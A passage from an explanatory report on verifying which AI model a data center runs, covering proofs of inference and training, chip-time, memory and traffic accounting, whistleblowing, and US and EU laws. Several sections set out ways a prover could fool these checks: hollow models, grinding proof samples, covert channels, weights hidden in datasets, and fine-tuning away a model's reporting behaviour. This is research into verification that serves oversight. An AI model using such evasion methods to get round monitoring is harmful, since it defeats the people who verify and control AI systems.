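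*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of inference as showing that the provider possesses a valid computation, whichever GPU performed it. The proof doesn't show what happened in the facility when the request arrived. If model M3 wrote the answer and model M2 would have written the same one, the prover can still produce a valid proof for M2.

### Turning a network into equations

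Proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the prover first has to write out the model's computation as a long list of them. The small network used earlier to explain hashes will do as an example:

y = 3·max(0, 2x) + 5·max(0, x − 1)

For x = 2, the two inner results are 4 and 1. Neither is negative, so the max leaves them unchanged, and y is 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17. The prover records all these values, commits to the record, and must show that each value follows from the earlier ones and the committed weights. Because the max is neither an addition nor a multiplication, designers usually handle it with a public table of allowed input-output pairs, such as (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the prover shows that its recorded input and output are a pair in the table. Tables also handle exponentials and other functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications.

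Checking the record line by line would take as long as running the model, but random tests are much quicker. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. If the prover claims that A · B = Z, the verifier can pick a random vector v and compare A · (B · v) with Z · v. For example, take

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    claimed Z = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |                | 43  51 |
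```

The last entry of Z should be 50. With v = (1, 2), A · (B · v) is (63, 143) but Z · v is (63, 145), so the claim fails. The vector (1, 0) would have missed the error, so real systems draw the random numbers from a very large range. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the test takes about 800 million multiplications, compared with 4.4 trillion for the full product.

In a real proof, the verifier doesn't have the weight matrix. The sumcheck protocol therefore uses a series of random challenges to reduce the whole product to a claim about one random combination of the weights. The prover then shows that the claimed value of that combination matches the committed weights. The prover derives the challenges by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it doesn't need to interact with the verifier, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

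Each opened combination still leaks a little about the weights, like one more equation in a system with many unknowns. *Sable* doesn't hide these values, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this leakage by mixing random masks into the committed data and the answers.

### The price of whole numbers

The tests use arithmetic modulo a prime number p, where results wrap around like the hours on a clock. Sums in this arithmetic are the same in any order, but on AI chips they can depend on the order because of rounding. Most designs therefore replace the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result, and the proof applies to that version.

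Wrapping could let a dishonest prover pass the test with a wrong result. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 5 equals 1, so the prover could record the product as 1 instead of 15. Real systems use much larger primes, but language models also produce large numbers. Solberg's p is about 2³¹, and some intermediate sums in a model can reach 2³⁰. The system therefore has to prove, for every step, that the numbers stay small enough not to wrap.

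The integer version also behaves differently from the original. The top token from Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B matches the original's at only 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text set. The loss of ability may be smaller than that suggests, since integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

To get exact proofs for its ordinary traffic, a facility would have to serve the integer version to its users. Solberg wrote software that does this, and it generates text as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request. With 32 requests at once, it runs at 79 percent of the 8-bit version's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. The registry would need an entry for the integer version and another for the conversion, as with any quantized copy.

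### From zkLLM to FlashProve

Cryptographers started with very small models. ZKML, an early system, took about an hour to prove one run of a GPT-2 with 81 million weights. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which handled models with up to 13 billion weights. Song reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of Llama-2-13B on an Nvidia A100.

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes it as the work of the company's Frontier Red Team with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Anthropic's reported results include:

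| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, covering about 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

The proving speed applies to batches. According to Solberg, FlashProve proves 24 requests together, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on another protocol that shares the Llama model's name, reports that proving a single request takes 58.8 seconds. These delays hardly matter to a treaty verifier who checks records weeks later.

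Anthropic calculated the GPU overhead relative to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison covers only prompt processing. Generating an answer takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead relative to a complete request should be lower.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) summarizes how Anthropic's technical report compares FlashProve with two other systems. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model as FlashProve. FlashProve needs about nine seconds at its batch speed, which would make it more than 5,000 times as fast if the hardware was comparable. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, which is close to FlashProve's speed. Attestable hasn't published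 its code, so outsiders can't confirm the speed or see exactly what its proofs cover.

*Sable* covers more of each reply but doesn't keep the weights secret. Each proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule and, when the model samples at random, the choices that follow from a fixed seed. On one GPU, *Sable* proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as it takes to compute the same tokens. A proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB. Solberg recommends the current version for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

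None of these systems is in routine commercial use yet. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the best evidence a company can show an auditor from a production service today is a log, and that Amazon Bedrock leaves this logging off by default.

### What FlashProve leaves unproved

In a blog post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could contribute to "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". The prototype is still far from able to do this for M2. According to Infobae, its main restrictions are that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, works only with mixture-of-experts models, and proves an integer version of the model that always picks the top token. It keeps the weights secret but reveals the architecture, from which a rival state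 might learn a good deal. The time a proof takes could also leak information about the weights, a problem Anthropic left for later work.

By default, each proof checks only the token right after the 1,024-token window, so it could easily miss a substitution. If M3 is a light fine-tune that picks the same token as M2 95 percent of the time, a one-token check would miss the substitution 95 percent of the time. If the tokens were independent, a 200-token check would miss it about once in 29,000 checks. FlashProve can check a whole reply, and Ticong reports no measurable loss of speed, so a verifier should insist on whole-reply checks.

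However, the option for whole replies uses a looser test that allows some tokens other than the top one. Anthropic's practical reason is that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched the integer model's top choice at every position. The integer model's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of text and 9.4 percent on another. At the lower rate, a 100-token reply would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching at every position.

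This is a serious problem for telling M2 from M3. If the facility serves an ordinary floating-point M2, the test has to allow for differences at 7 to 9 percent of positions, and a lightly fine-tuned M3 might differ from M2 no more often than that. The verifier can demand an exact match if the facility serves the integer version instead. FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply, because the remaining text is still a valid reply.

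Software errors are another concern. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's main properties and to build a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier, written in C++, has agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof but hasn't been formally verified. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. It also says auditors have to check the Lean statements by hand.

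The customer also has to get the model's commitment from a trustworthy source, since a provider could commit to the wrong weights and still produce a valid proof for every answer. Under an agreement, the registry could supply the commitment once someone had confirmed that it was made from M2's registered weights. The sealed audit environment could check this by recomputing the commitment from those weights, and would have to repeat the check only when the prover changed the model or used up the 16 million requests.

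Song describes another attack that secret weights make possible, called Hollow-LLM. The model has a large public architecture, but its hidden weights are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests. A prover could declare such a model, prove all its outputs honestly, and use the spare chips for M3.

### Proving one request in a thousand

If a proof takes k times as much GPU time as serving the request, and the prover proves a fraction f of its requests, the extra GPU time is

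extra = k · f

Proving 0.1 percent of requests at FlashProve's overhead therefore adds 7.2 percent (72 × 0.001) to GPU time, or 9.4 percent at the heaviest load. These figures again use prompt processing as the baseline. If generating a token takes three to five times as much GPU time as reading one, the overhead for a facility that mostly generates tokens would be about 1.4 to 3.1 percent.

A sample that large has a reasonable chance of catching even rare use of M3. If M3 wrote the 500 valuable research answers in the earlier example, proving one request in 1,000 would give a 39 percent chance of checking at least one of them, compared with 4.9 percent for proving one in 10,000.

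For a facility with 100 million short requests a day, the prover would have to make 100,000 proofs. This would occupy about 11 H100s and produce 1.9 TB of proofs a day, and the verifier would need about 24 processor threads to check them. Real research requests are much longer. At the same speed, a request with 100,000 tokens would take 15 minutes of GPU time to prove. It would probably take longer, because the work of relating each token to all earlier ones grows with the square of the length. In Solberg's tests, that work made up about half the total at 16,384 tokens.

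Serving the integer version may cost more than making the proofs. If all requests ran at 79 percent of normal speed, the facility would need about 27 percent more chips to do the same work, however few answers the verifier sampled.

As with replay, the verifier has to choose the sample. A prover that derived the sample by hashing its own commitment could change a salt and try again until the sample missed every false answer. Song reports that such an attack on *Seal, Then Sample*, which proves randomly chosen parts of a model's computation, takes 12.5 milliseconds. A random number from the verifier, or from a public source that neither side controls, would prevent the attack.

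A state would probably want to hide its research text as well as its weights, but FlashProve's verifier needs to see the question and the answer. To hide this text, the prover would also have to prove that it matches the hash recorded by the network tap. The added proving time looks manageable. In Solberg's system, the main part of proving one common hash function takes about 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block, or roughly a millisecond for a 24 KB exchange.

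### Opening random paths

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of each computation. The server records the value of every unit in the network and commits to the record with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random unit in the last layer, and the server opens its value, the values of the units that feed into it (its parents), and the weights between them. The verifier then checks that

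a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

where a_j is the unit's value, a_i are its parents' values, w_ij are the weights and φ is the activation function. Suppose the parents have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the weights are 2, −1 and 3. The sum is 2 − 4 + 6 = 4, so if φ is max(0, ·), the unit's value should be 4. If the server recorded 7, the verifier has caught it. If the value is right, the verifier picks one of the parents at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

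Checking units along a path works better than checking scattered units because errors tend to appear only in the late layers, and the verifier already knows the correct input. To pass with a false output, a server must connect it to the true input through values that fit the declared weights along most paths.

A full proof would expose any false output, however small the difference. The path test is meant to expose only a model whose behavior differs substantially from the declared one, and M3 may be too close to M2 for that. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test detected every model with very different behavior, and several attempts to forge a record failed. But it is still a conjecture that forgery is hard in general. Each check also reveals real weights, so the method suits published models better than it suits M2. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero knowledge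 and expect the method would still be much faster than full proofs.

*FlashProve-Next* avoids the integer version but loses certainty in a different way. The model runs in its normal number format, and the prover later proves randomly chosen blocks of the computation to within a rounding tolerance. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model to save money, and a verifier could tighten them, though this would require more computation. A state that wanted M3 to change a few key decisions in M2's text would be much harder to catch. The largest model with a full-strength proof so far has only 0.6 billion weights, and the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

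*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on methods that let several computers work on data without revealing it to one another. One of its protocols was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method in the paper's comparison on one forward pass of Llama-2-7B, but the protocol doesn't offer the same guarantees.

### Proving a training run

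Proving a training run is much harder, because a large run has many steps and each one also changes the weights. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, the chips used for a 60-day run would need about 82,000 years to prove it.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), argue that this cost comes from proving the whole computation at once. They propose to record the run as it happens and prove only a random sample of it. Before training, the prover publishes

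h = H(H(specification) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(w₀))

where the specification describes the architecture and training procedure, w₀ is the starting weights, and each root comes from a Merkle tree. All three stay secret. A first proof ties the run to these commitments.

At every training step, the chips hash six intermediate results from each layer and add the hashes to a chain. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers. Without the taps, the prover could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place. The auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals which steps it wants to check.

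For each of those steps, the prover loads the saved weights, repeats the step, and feeds the intermediate results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The program confirms that the results match the earlier hashes, then checks a random selection of the calculations behind them. The virtual machine would have built-in routines for the chips' own number formats, so the developer could train the model normally instead of converting it to integers.

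Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token). Most of the increase comes from making the chips' results exactly repeatable, which added 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Hashing should add another 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Keeping the weights from the latest 100 steps would take 81 TB of storage, which is cheap at this scale.

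These percentages are not directly comparable to the 500,000-fold estimate because they cover only the extra work during training. They leave out the work of generating the proofs, which will depend on how many steps the verifier samples. If a prover falsified 300 steps out of a million, the verifier would need to sample about 10,000 steps for a 95 percent chance of including at least one false step. A verifier worried about small changes might therefore need a very large number of proofs, and nobody yet knows how much computation each would take.

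The low estimate also assumes that the developer avoids splitting single matrix multiplications among several chips, or finds a better way to make the results repeatable. Current methods of making them repeatable reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent. The taps can't capture traffic inside a server, and engineers still have to work out how to match the data on the cables to the numbers in the training step. These are among 13 open problems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list. They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips.

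The first version would cover only the pretraining of dense models in a single data center. It wouldn't yet work for reinforcement learning or for mixture-of-experts models, such as the one Anthropic used to test FlashProve. If M3 is a fine-tune that gained its research skills through reinforcement learning, no proof would cover the part of its history that matters most. At best, the verifier could have proof of M1's pretraining and would have to check everything after that by other means.

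## Finding a model that was never declared

Hash comparisons, replays, proofs and tests of descent all start from something the prover has presented. If the prover hides M3, none of these tests can be applied to it, so M2 can pass them all while M3 runs in the same facility.

To rule out a hidden model, the verifier has to show that nothing else ran. The only way to do that is to measure everything the facility did, without relying on the prover's word, and subtract what the declarations explain:

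unexplained activity = measured total − activity explained by declared models

M3 can't be in the remainder if the remainder is too small to contain it. Scher and Thiergart describe this procedure for chip time. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the verifier check the entries, and argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They call this a "non-trivial argument" for most methods of classifying what chips do.

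Baker and colleagues prefer counting chips to tracking electricity, data or algorithms, because AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space. But M3's weights are also data, and a prover could carry them in a pocket. A verifier therefore needs to account for the facility's traffic and memory as well as its chip time.

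### Traffic, memory and chip time

Cankaya assumes that a monitored group of servers can communicate with the outside only through tapped cables. In principle, auditors could then recompute all or nearly all the outgoing traffic from the incoming requests and the registered models. If a hidden M3 answers a researcher elsewhere in the building, its answer crosses a tapped cable, and auditors can't reproduce the data behind the recorded hash with any registered model.

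The rest of the traffic also needs explaining, and what it contains is still an open question. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the traffic from model requests and answers. If a facility sends out 1 TB a day and can explain 99.9 percent of it, the unexplained 1 GB could hold about 160 million words of M3's advice.

An operator can also hide messages in the headers and timing of ordinary packets. An active warden, a device that rewrites both as traffic passes through, would remove these messages. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch, and nobody has yet built one from the hardwired logic he thinks a treaty would probably need.

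The taps reveal little about work that stays inside the group. M3's training could run on a few hundred chips while the cable carried only the command to start. To monitor training, Cankaya would either enlarge the monitored group, perhaps to the whole training cluster, or tap the much faster links inside the group.

Accounting for all the memory in each machine would reveal M3 wherever its weights were stored. Registered weights and the verifier's random data would together have to fill that memory, which memory challenges could confirm. Suppose a server has 2 TB of memory and M2 takes up 810 GB. If the verifier fills the other 1,190 GB, there is no room for a 200 GB model.

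This works on a paused machine, but a running one needs memory for software and for intermediate results that change with every token. If M2 needs 600 GB for these, the verifier can fill only 590 GB, and M3 would fit easily in the working space. The prover could commit to a snapshot of that space, and auditors could later recompute what it should have contained. That would extend replay from the model's outputs to the contents of memory, but nobody has demonstrated it on a busy server. Cankaya lists a forthcoming paper on "computational accounting", a method that would fill all the memory, including the small caches near the processors, but this version is for paused machines.

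For chip time, Baker and colleagues outline three methods. The simplest counts the hours that chips were active, perhaps with an electricity meter on each server, and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the declared work. It can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, so the result depends heavily on the value the verifier assumes.

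For example, 100,000 chips running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If an honest facility achieves 40 percent utilization and the verifier assumes 42 percent, the declared work accounts for only 68.6 million of them, and the other 3.4 million look like a violation. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the prover secretly achieves 42, the prover has 3.4 million chip-hours left for undeclared work and its account still balances. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume a high figure and help honest facilities reach it. But some facilities have good reasons to fall short, such as keeping chips free to answer users quickly.

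Their next method estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw. This relation depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data moves to and from memory, and the temperature. Meta found that the training speed of its Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Measuring each chip separately would reduce the error but might require millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

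The remaining method compares the pattern of power use and data traffic over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. It might reveal training on a server that was supposed to be answering requests. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a prover could do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while still producing the expected pattern.

A prover could also account for undeclared chip use by exaggerating its declared work. It could report the same job twice, or submit code containing calculations that it never runs. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates and inspecting the code, and consider the unused calculations harder to catch. A prover could also hide chip time in declared work that doesn't involve AI. They give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, which would at least warrant further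 questions.

Cankaya suggests a finer check based on replay. Because rounding can reveal how many requests a chip processed together, a replay can also help show how busy the chip was. The verifier could simulate the memory and computing power that the declared work needed and compare the result with the number of tokens the facility produced. He only sketches this idea and is waiting for others to publish work on it.

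### Training a successor inside

Suppose the prover makes M3 by fine-tuning M2 on a billion tokens, and M2 uses 100 billion weights for each token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two for the forward pass and roughly four to work out how to change the weights. The total is

6 × 10¹¹ weights × 10⁹ tokens = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

where 6 × 10¹¹ is six operations for each of the 10¹¹ weights. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak, would need 1.5 million seconds, or some 420 hours. Spread evenly over 100,000 chips, the work would take 15 seconds.

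No developer would run it that way, because loading the model onto so many chips would take longer than the training. The 15-second figure illustrates how small the job is compared with the facility. Even if an account of the month's chip time left only 1 percent unexplained, which would be impressive accuracy, about 1,700 such fine-tunes could fit in that 1 percent.

The table compares the light fine-tune with two larger ways of making M3, all at the same chip speed. The reinforcement learning run uses ten million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, and full retraining uses ten trillion tokens. The last column shows how long each would take on an isolated group of 128 chips.

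| How the prover makes M3 | Chip-hours | Share of a month's chip time at the facility | Time on 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune | 420 | 0.0006% | 3.3 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 110,000 | 0.15% | 36 days |
| Full retraining | 4.2 million | 5.8% | 3.7 years |

The figure for reinforcement learning is probably too low, because generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does.

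An account of chip time with a 1 percent error would expose full retraining if the prover did it within a month. Spread over a year, the retraining would use only about 0.5 percent of the chip time and could escape detection. But the prover would have to store the model's weights and optimizer state for the whole year, which would give the verifier many chances to find them in memory.

The 128-chip group comes from a proposal by Scher and Thiergart to connect the chips in each group by fast links but give the group a very slow link to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for the weight updates that chips exchange during training. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and they regard it as one of the more promising options. Secret retraining would be impractical because it would be confined to one group and take years, but the light fine-tune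 would still take only an afternoon.

Accounting for each server's time separately would still leave enough time for the fine-tune. If the verifier allowed 1 percent of each server's time to go unexplained, every server could have 7.2 unexplained hours a month. Eight servers with eight chips each could complete the fine-tune in 6.5 hours. Simultaneous gaps on eight neighboring servers would look odd, so the verifier should compare the timing of the gaps as well as their length.

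Running M3 afterwards also takes little chip time. Five hundred research answers a day, at 100,000 tokens each, require about 10¹⁹ operations. That is seven chip-hours at training speed, or about 70 if generating text is only a tenth as efficient, so three chips running full time would be enough. But M3's weights have to stay in memory as long as it is in use. If M3 is a full copy with 100 billion weights, they take up 200 GB at two bytes each, and a check of memory is much more likely to find M3 than a check of chip time. If M3 is M2 with a 1 GB adapter, the unexplained part is 200 times smaller and could go unnoticed among the intermediate results.

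### Bringing a successor in

The prover could instead train M3 elsewhere and bring it into the declared facility. The incoming data are much harder to hide than the computing in the previous example.

Suppose the cables are under control and the prover has only a covert channel of one kilobit per second, such as a faint radio signal. Transferring a 200 GB model (1.6 × 10¹² bits) would take 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 50 years. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to four would cut this to about 13 years. A 1 GB adapter for a model already in the building would take about 93 days, or 23 days after the same rounding.

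These times depend on how fast data leaks. At 100 kilobits per second, the full model would arrive in six months and the adapter in less than a day. Cankaya suggests jamming radio signals and filtering power lines to keep leaks below the kilobit-per-second range. These defenses exist for small secure rooms, but companies build the strictest power-line filters in small numbers and mostly by hand. Nobody has yet shown that cheaper versions could protect a whole data center.

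Ordinary routes into the facility matter at least as much as covert ones. A 400-gigabit-per-second network cable could carry all 200 GB of M3 in four seconds, so the verifier has to check incoming files as well as outgoing answers. Weight files would have to match the registry, so a prover might disguise M3 as part of a dataset. M3 would make up 0.5 percent of a 40 TB collection of training text, so about 600 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of hitting some of it.

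Hidden model weights are easiest to recognize in plain text, because real text has very different letter and word frequencies. Baker and colleagues suggest testing for this difference and asking the prover to show where sampled data came from, for example by giving its position in a public dataset. Weights are harder to detect in images and video, where small changes to pixels look like ordinary noise. People can also carry weights in on a drive, so Cankaya's design requires continuous monitoring of who enters and which devices they touch.

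Good control of incoming data could therefore keep out a large model trained elsewhere, and perhaps also an adapter if inspections were frequent enough. It would do much less to prevent a successor from being made on site, because M2's weights are already there. A billion tokens of training text take up about 4 GB, which would take a year to bring in through a leak of one kilobit per second, but M2 could generate the text inside the facility with about a third as many operations as the fine-tune. The prover might only need to send instructions, and a page of text would get through the leak in 24 seconds.

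The same limits make it hard to get M3 out. If the prover trained it secretly in a sealed facility, exporting the full model through the leak would also take 50 years, so the prover would have to use M3 where it was made. Scher and Thiergart similarly propose using strong security to keep a declared model's weights in one data center, then watching that data center closely. Confinement would at least keep a hidden successor in the facility that the verifier is searching.

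### How far accounting can go

Cankaya doesn't expect broad totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the share of chips used for training, to be enough against covert development. The fine-tuning example supports this view, because no plausible improvement in power meters would reveal a job that uses six millionths of a month's chip time. He therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify every forward pass. In a complete record of that kind, even a tiny fine-tune would appear as an unexplained entry. Such a record is hard to complete because much of the work never crosses an outside cable.

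Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about detecting work as large as the full retraining in the table. Their framework leaves out small uses of a powerful model, but they think network taps or security features in the chips might detect these, while power sensors probably wouldn't. The strongest taps would have to capture all traffic between individual chips, which means redesigning equipment that manufacturers often build into the same package as the chip. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but capture less.

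They expect external devices to suit an agreement best in its early years, when a small fraction of undeclared chip time doesn't matter much. As training methods improve, the same amount of unexplained time becomes more useful. If the computing needed to retrain M3 fell by two-thirds each year, the 4.2 million chip-hours would shrink to about 460,000 after two years, which would fit within the 1 percent of chip time left unexplained in the account.

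Scher and Thiergart are more cautious even about large training runs. They conclude that it looks difficult to verify that known chips aren't being used for one, partly because of such gains in efficiency and partly because developers are getting better at spreading training over many sites. Most of the methods they reviewed in 2024 still needed years of research. But they think a broad range of agreements could be verified soon if governments cared enough, because physical inspections can often stand in for missing technology.

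Harack and colleagues, in the Oxford report, judge that rules on data-center computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would combine simple monitoring devices in each data center with a separate data center that both sides have checked. Their conclusion already assumes that algorithms will improve quickly and that training across many small sites will work almost as well as training in one place. But it concerns rules on computation in general. A rule against large training runs can leave far more activity unexplained than a rule against any unapproved successor can, so five years might be enough to make the first verifiable but not the second.

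### What the staff would know

A fine-tuning run too small for the meters to detect may still be widely known among the staff, since someone has to choose the data, reserve the chips and decide who may use the result. Baker and colleagues list the people who might know about undeclared work in a known facility, including the researchers who did it, the managers who ordered it, the staff who run the machines, and any engineers who helped spoof the monitoring equipment.

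Whistleblower programs already work in other fields. According to Baker and colleagues, the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, with rewards of 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information helped secure. An agreement on AI could offer similar rewards, and perhaps asylum. The verifier could discourage invented accusations by paying only for allegations it had independently confirmed.

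A government that controls the offices and computers could block a whistleblower's messages, so encrypted email may not be enough. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a longer visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something. Inside, employees could read the prover's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer. The verifier would receive only a hash of the text, to confirm that these were the same declarations the prover had made elsewhere.

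Employees can be useful witnesses without knowing that anyone has broken the rules. An engineer might notice that the declarations omit a model she used last week, or that a group of servers listed as idle was too busy to accept her job. In interviews, the verifier could ask many employees the same narrow questions and compare the answers with each other and with the registry. METR's interviews at Anthropic show that a company may let outsiders talk to its staff. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse the technology.

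Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Their effectiveness depends largely on how many people have to keep the secret. The published reports credit 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knew had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent with 287 people and 5 percent with five. The real chance for the small group would probably be lower, since the prover would choose its most loyal staff.

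Secret retraining might still involve hundreds of people, but a light fine-tune could involve five, and automated research reduces the number further. If M2 writes the code, prepares the data and starts the run, the only human who knows may be the one who gave the order. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, maintenance workers and overseers, though a technician who replaces a failed power supply may not know what the server is computing.

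National intelligence agencies could also look for a hidden model without the prover's cooperation, by recruiting informants or breaking into computers. Baker and colleagues count this as a separate layer of verification. Harack and colleagues expect less from it, because one state can't reliably learn the details of another's computations. A state can see new data centers and power lines, but a light fine-tune doesn't require building either.

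If AI systems replace most of the staff, they might also take over some of the whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to report violations and refuse to help with them. Scher and Thiergart think that a few years of research could probably make today's systems follow agreed principles of this kind, but that doing the same with more capable systems may be extremely difficult. A prover could also remove the behavior from its private copy of M2 with another small fine-tune, although the people who did so would then know about the violation.

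## Who does the checking, and what follows a failed check

An engineer who notices an undeclared model needs a list of declared models to check it against and an authority to report it to. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of the most capable models, but none of these laws requires a developer to list the models it uses only in-house. California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so other engineers would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

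### What developers have to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so if M2 exceeds the threshold, M3 does too, even if little computing separates them. The developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. For models it uses in-house, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The summary doesn't have to name the models. Anthropic recently finished three new models in about four months, so a model could be in use for weeks before a summary was due.

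New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes its amendment as bringing it closer to California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates a register of developers, not models. Every two years, each large developer must file a statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. The responsible office can add reporting duties by regulation, so it could perhaps require hashes of internal models without a new law. The RAISE Act as introduced would also have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

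The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The audit covers compliance with the act, including whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. If the developer promised in that framework that only reviewed models would do automated research, the auditor could reasonably ask which weights the research agents run and how the developer knows. But the act doesn't require developers to make this promise, and the state receives only a redacted copy of the audit.

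The European Union's AI Act requires more information about a model's history. Developers of general-purpose models must document the architecture, the training methods, the origin of the data and the computing used, and regulators can demand these documents. The documents outline a model's lineage but lack the hashes and checkpoints needed to test it. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so. For the most capable models, a voluntary code of practice adds a safety report and, with exceptions, outside evaluation. However, the act's main duties begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market, so they may not cover a model like M3.

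On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording would cover M3 even before its release. An outside auditor is then supposed to assess whether the company's controls work, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. An auditor who had never heard of M3 could still find that the controls on M1 and M2 work. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

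Federal policy may still change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new federal task force whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027. In a June 2026 executive order, the president asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A model that the company never publishes would presumably escape this review. Outsiders also can't tell how thorough the reviews are. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the president to publish the rules for these reviews.

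Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator with an employee's access could ask for the hash of the model behind a research agent and read the records of how the company made it. The table shows how each arrangement would apply to M3 if the developer used it only in-house.

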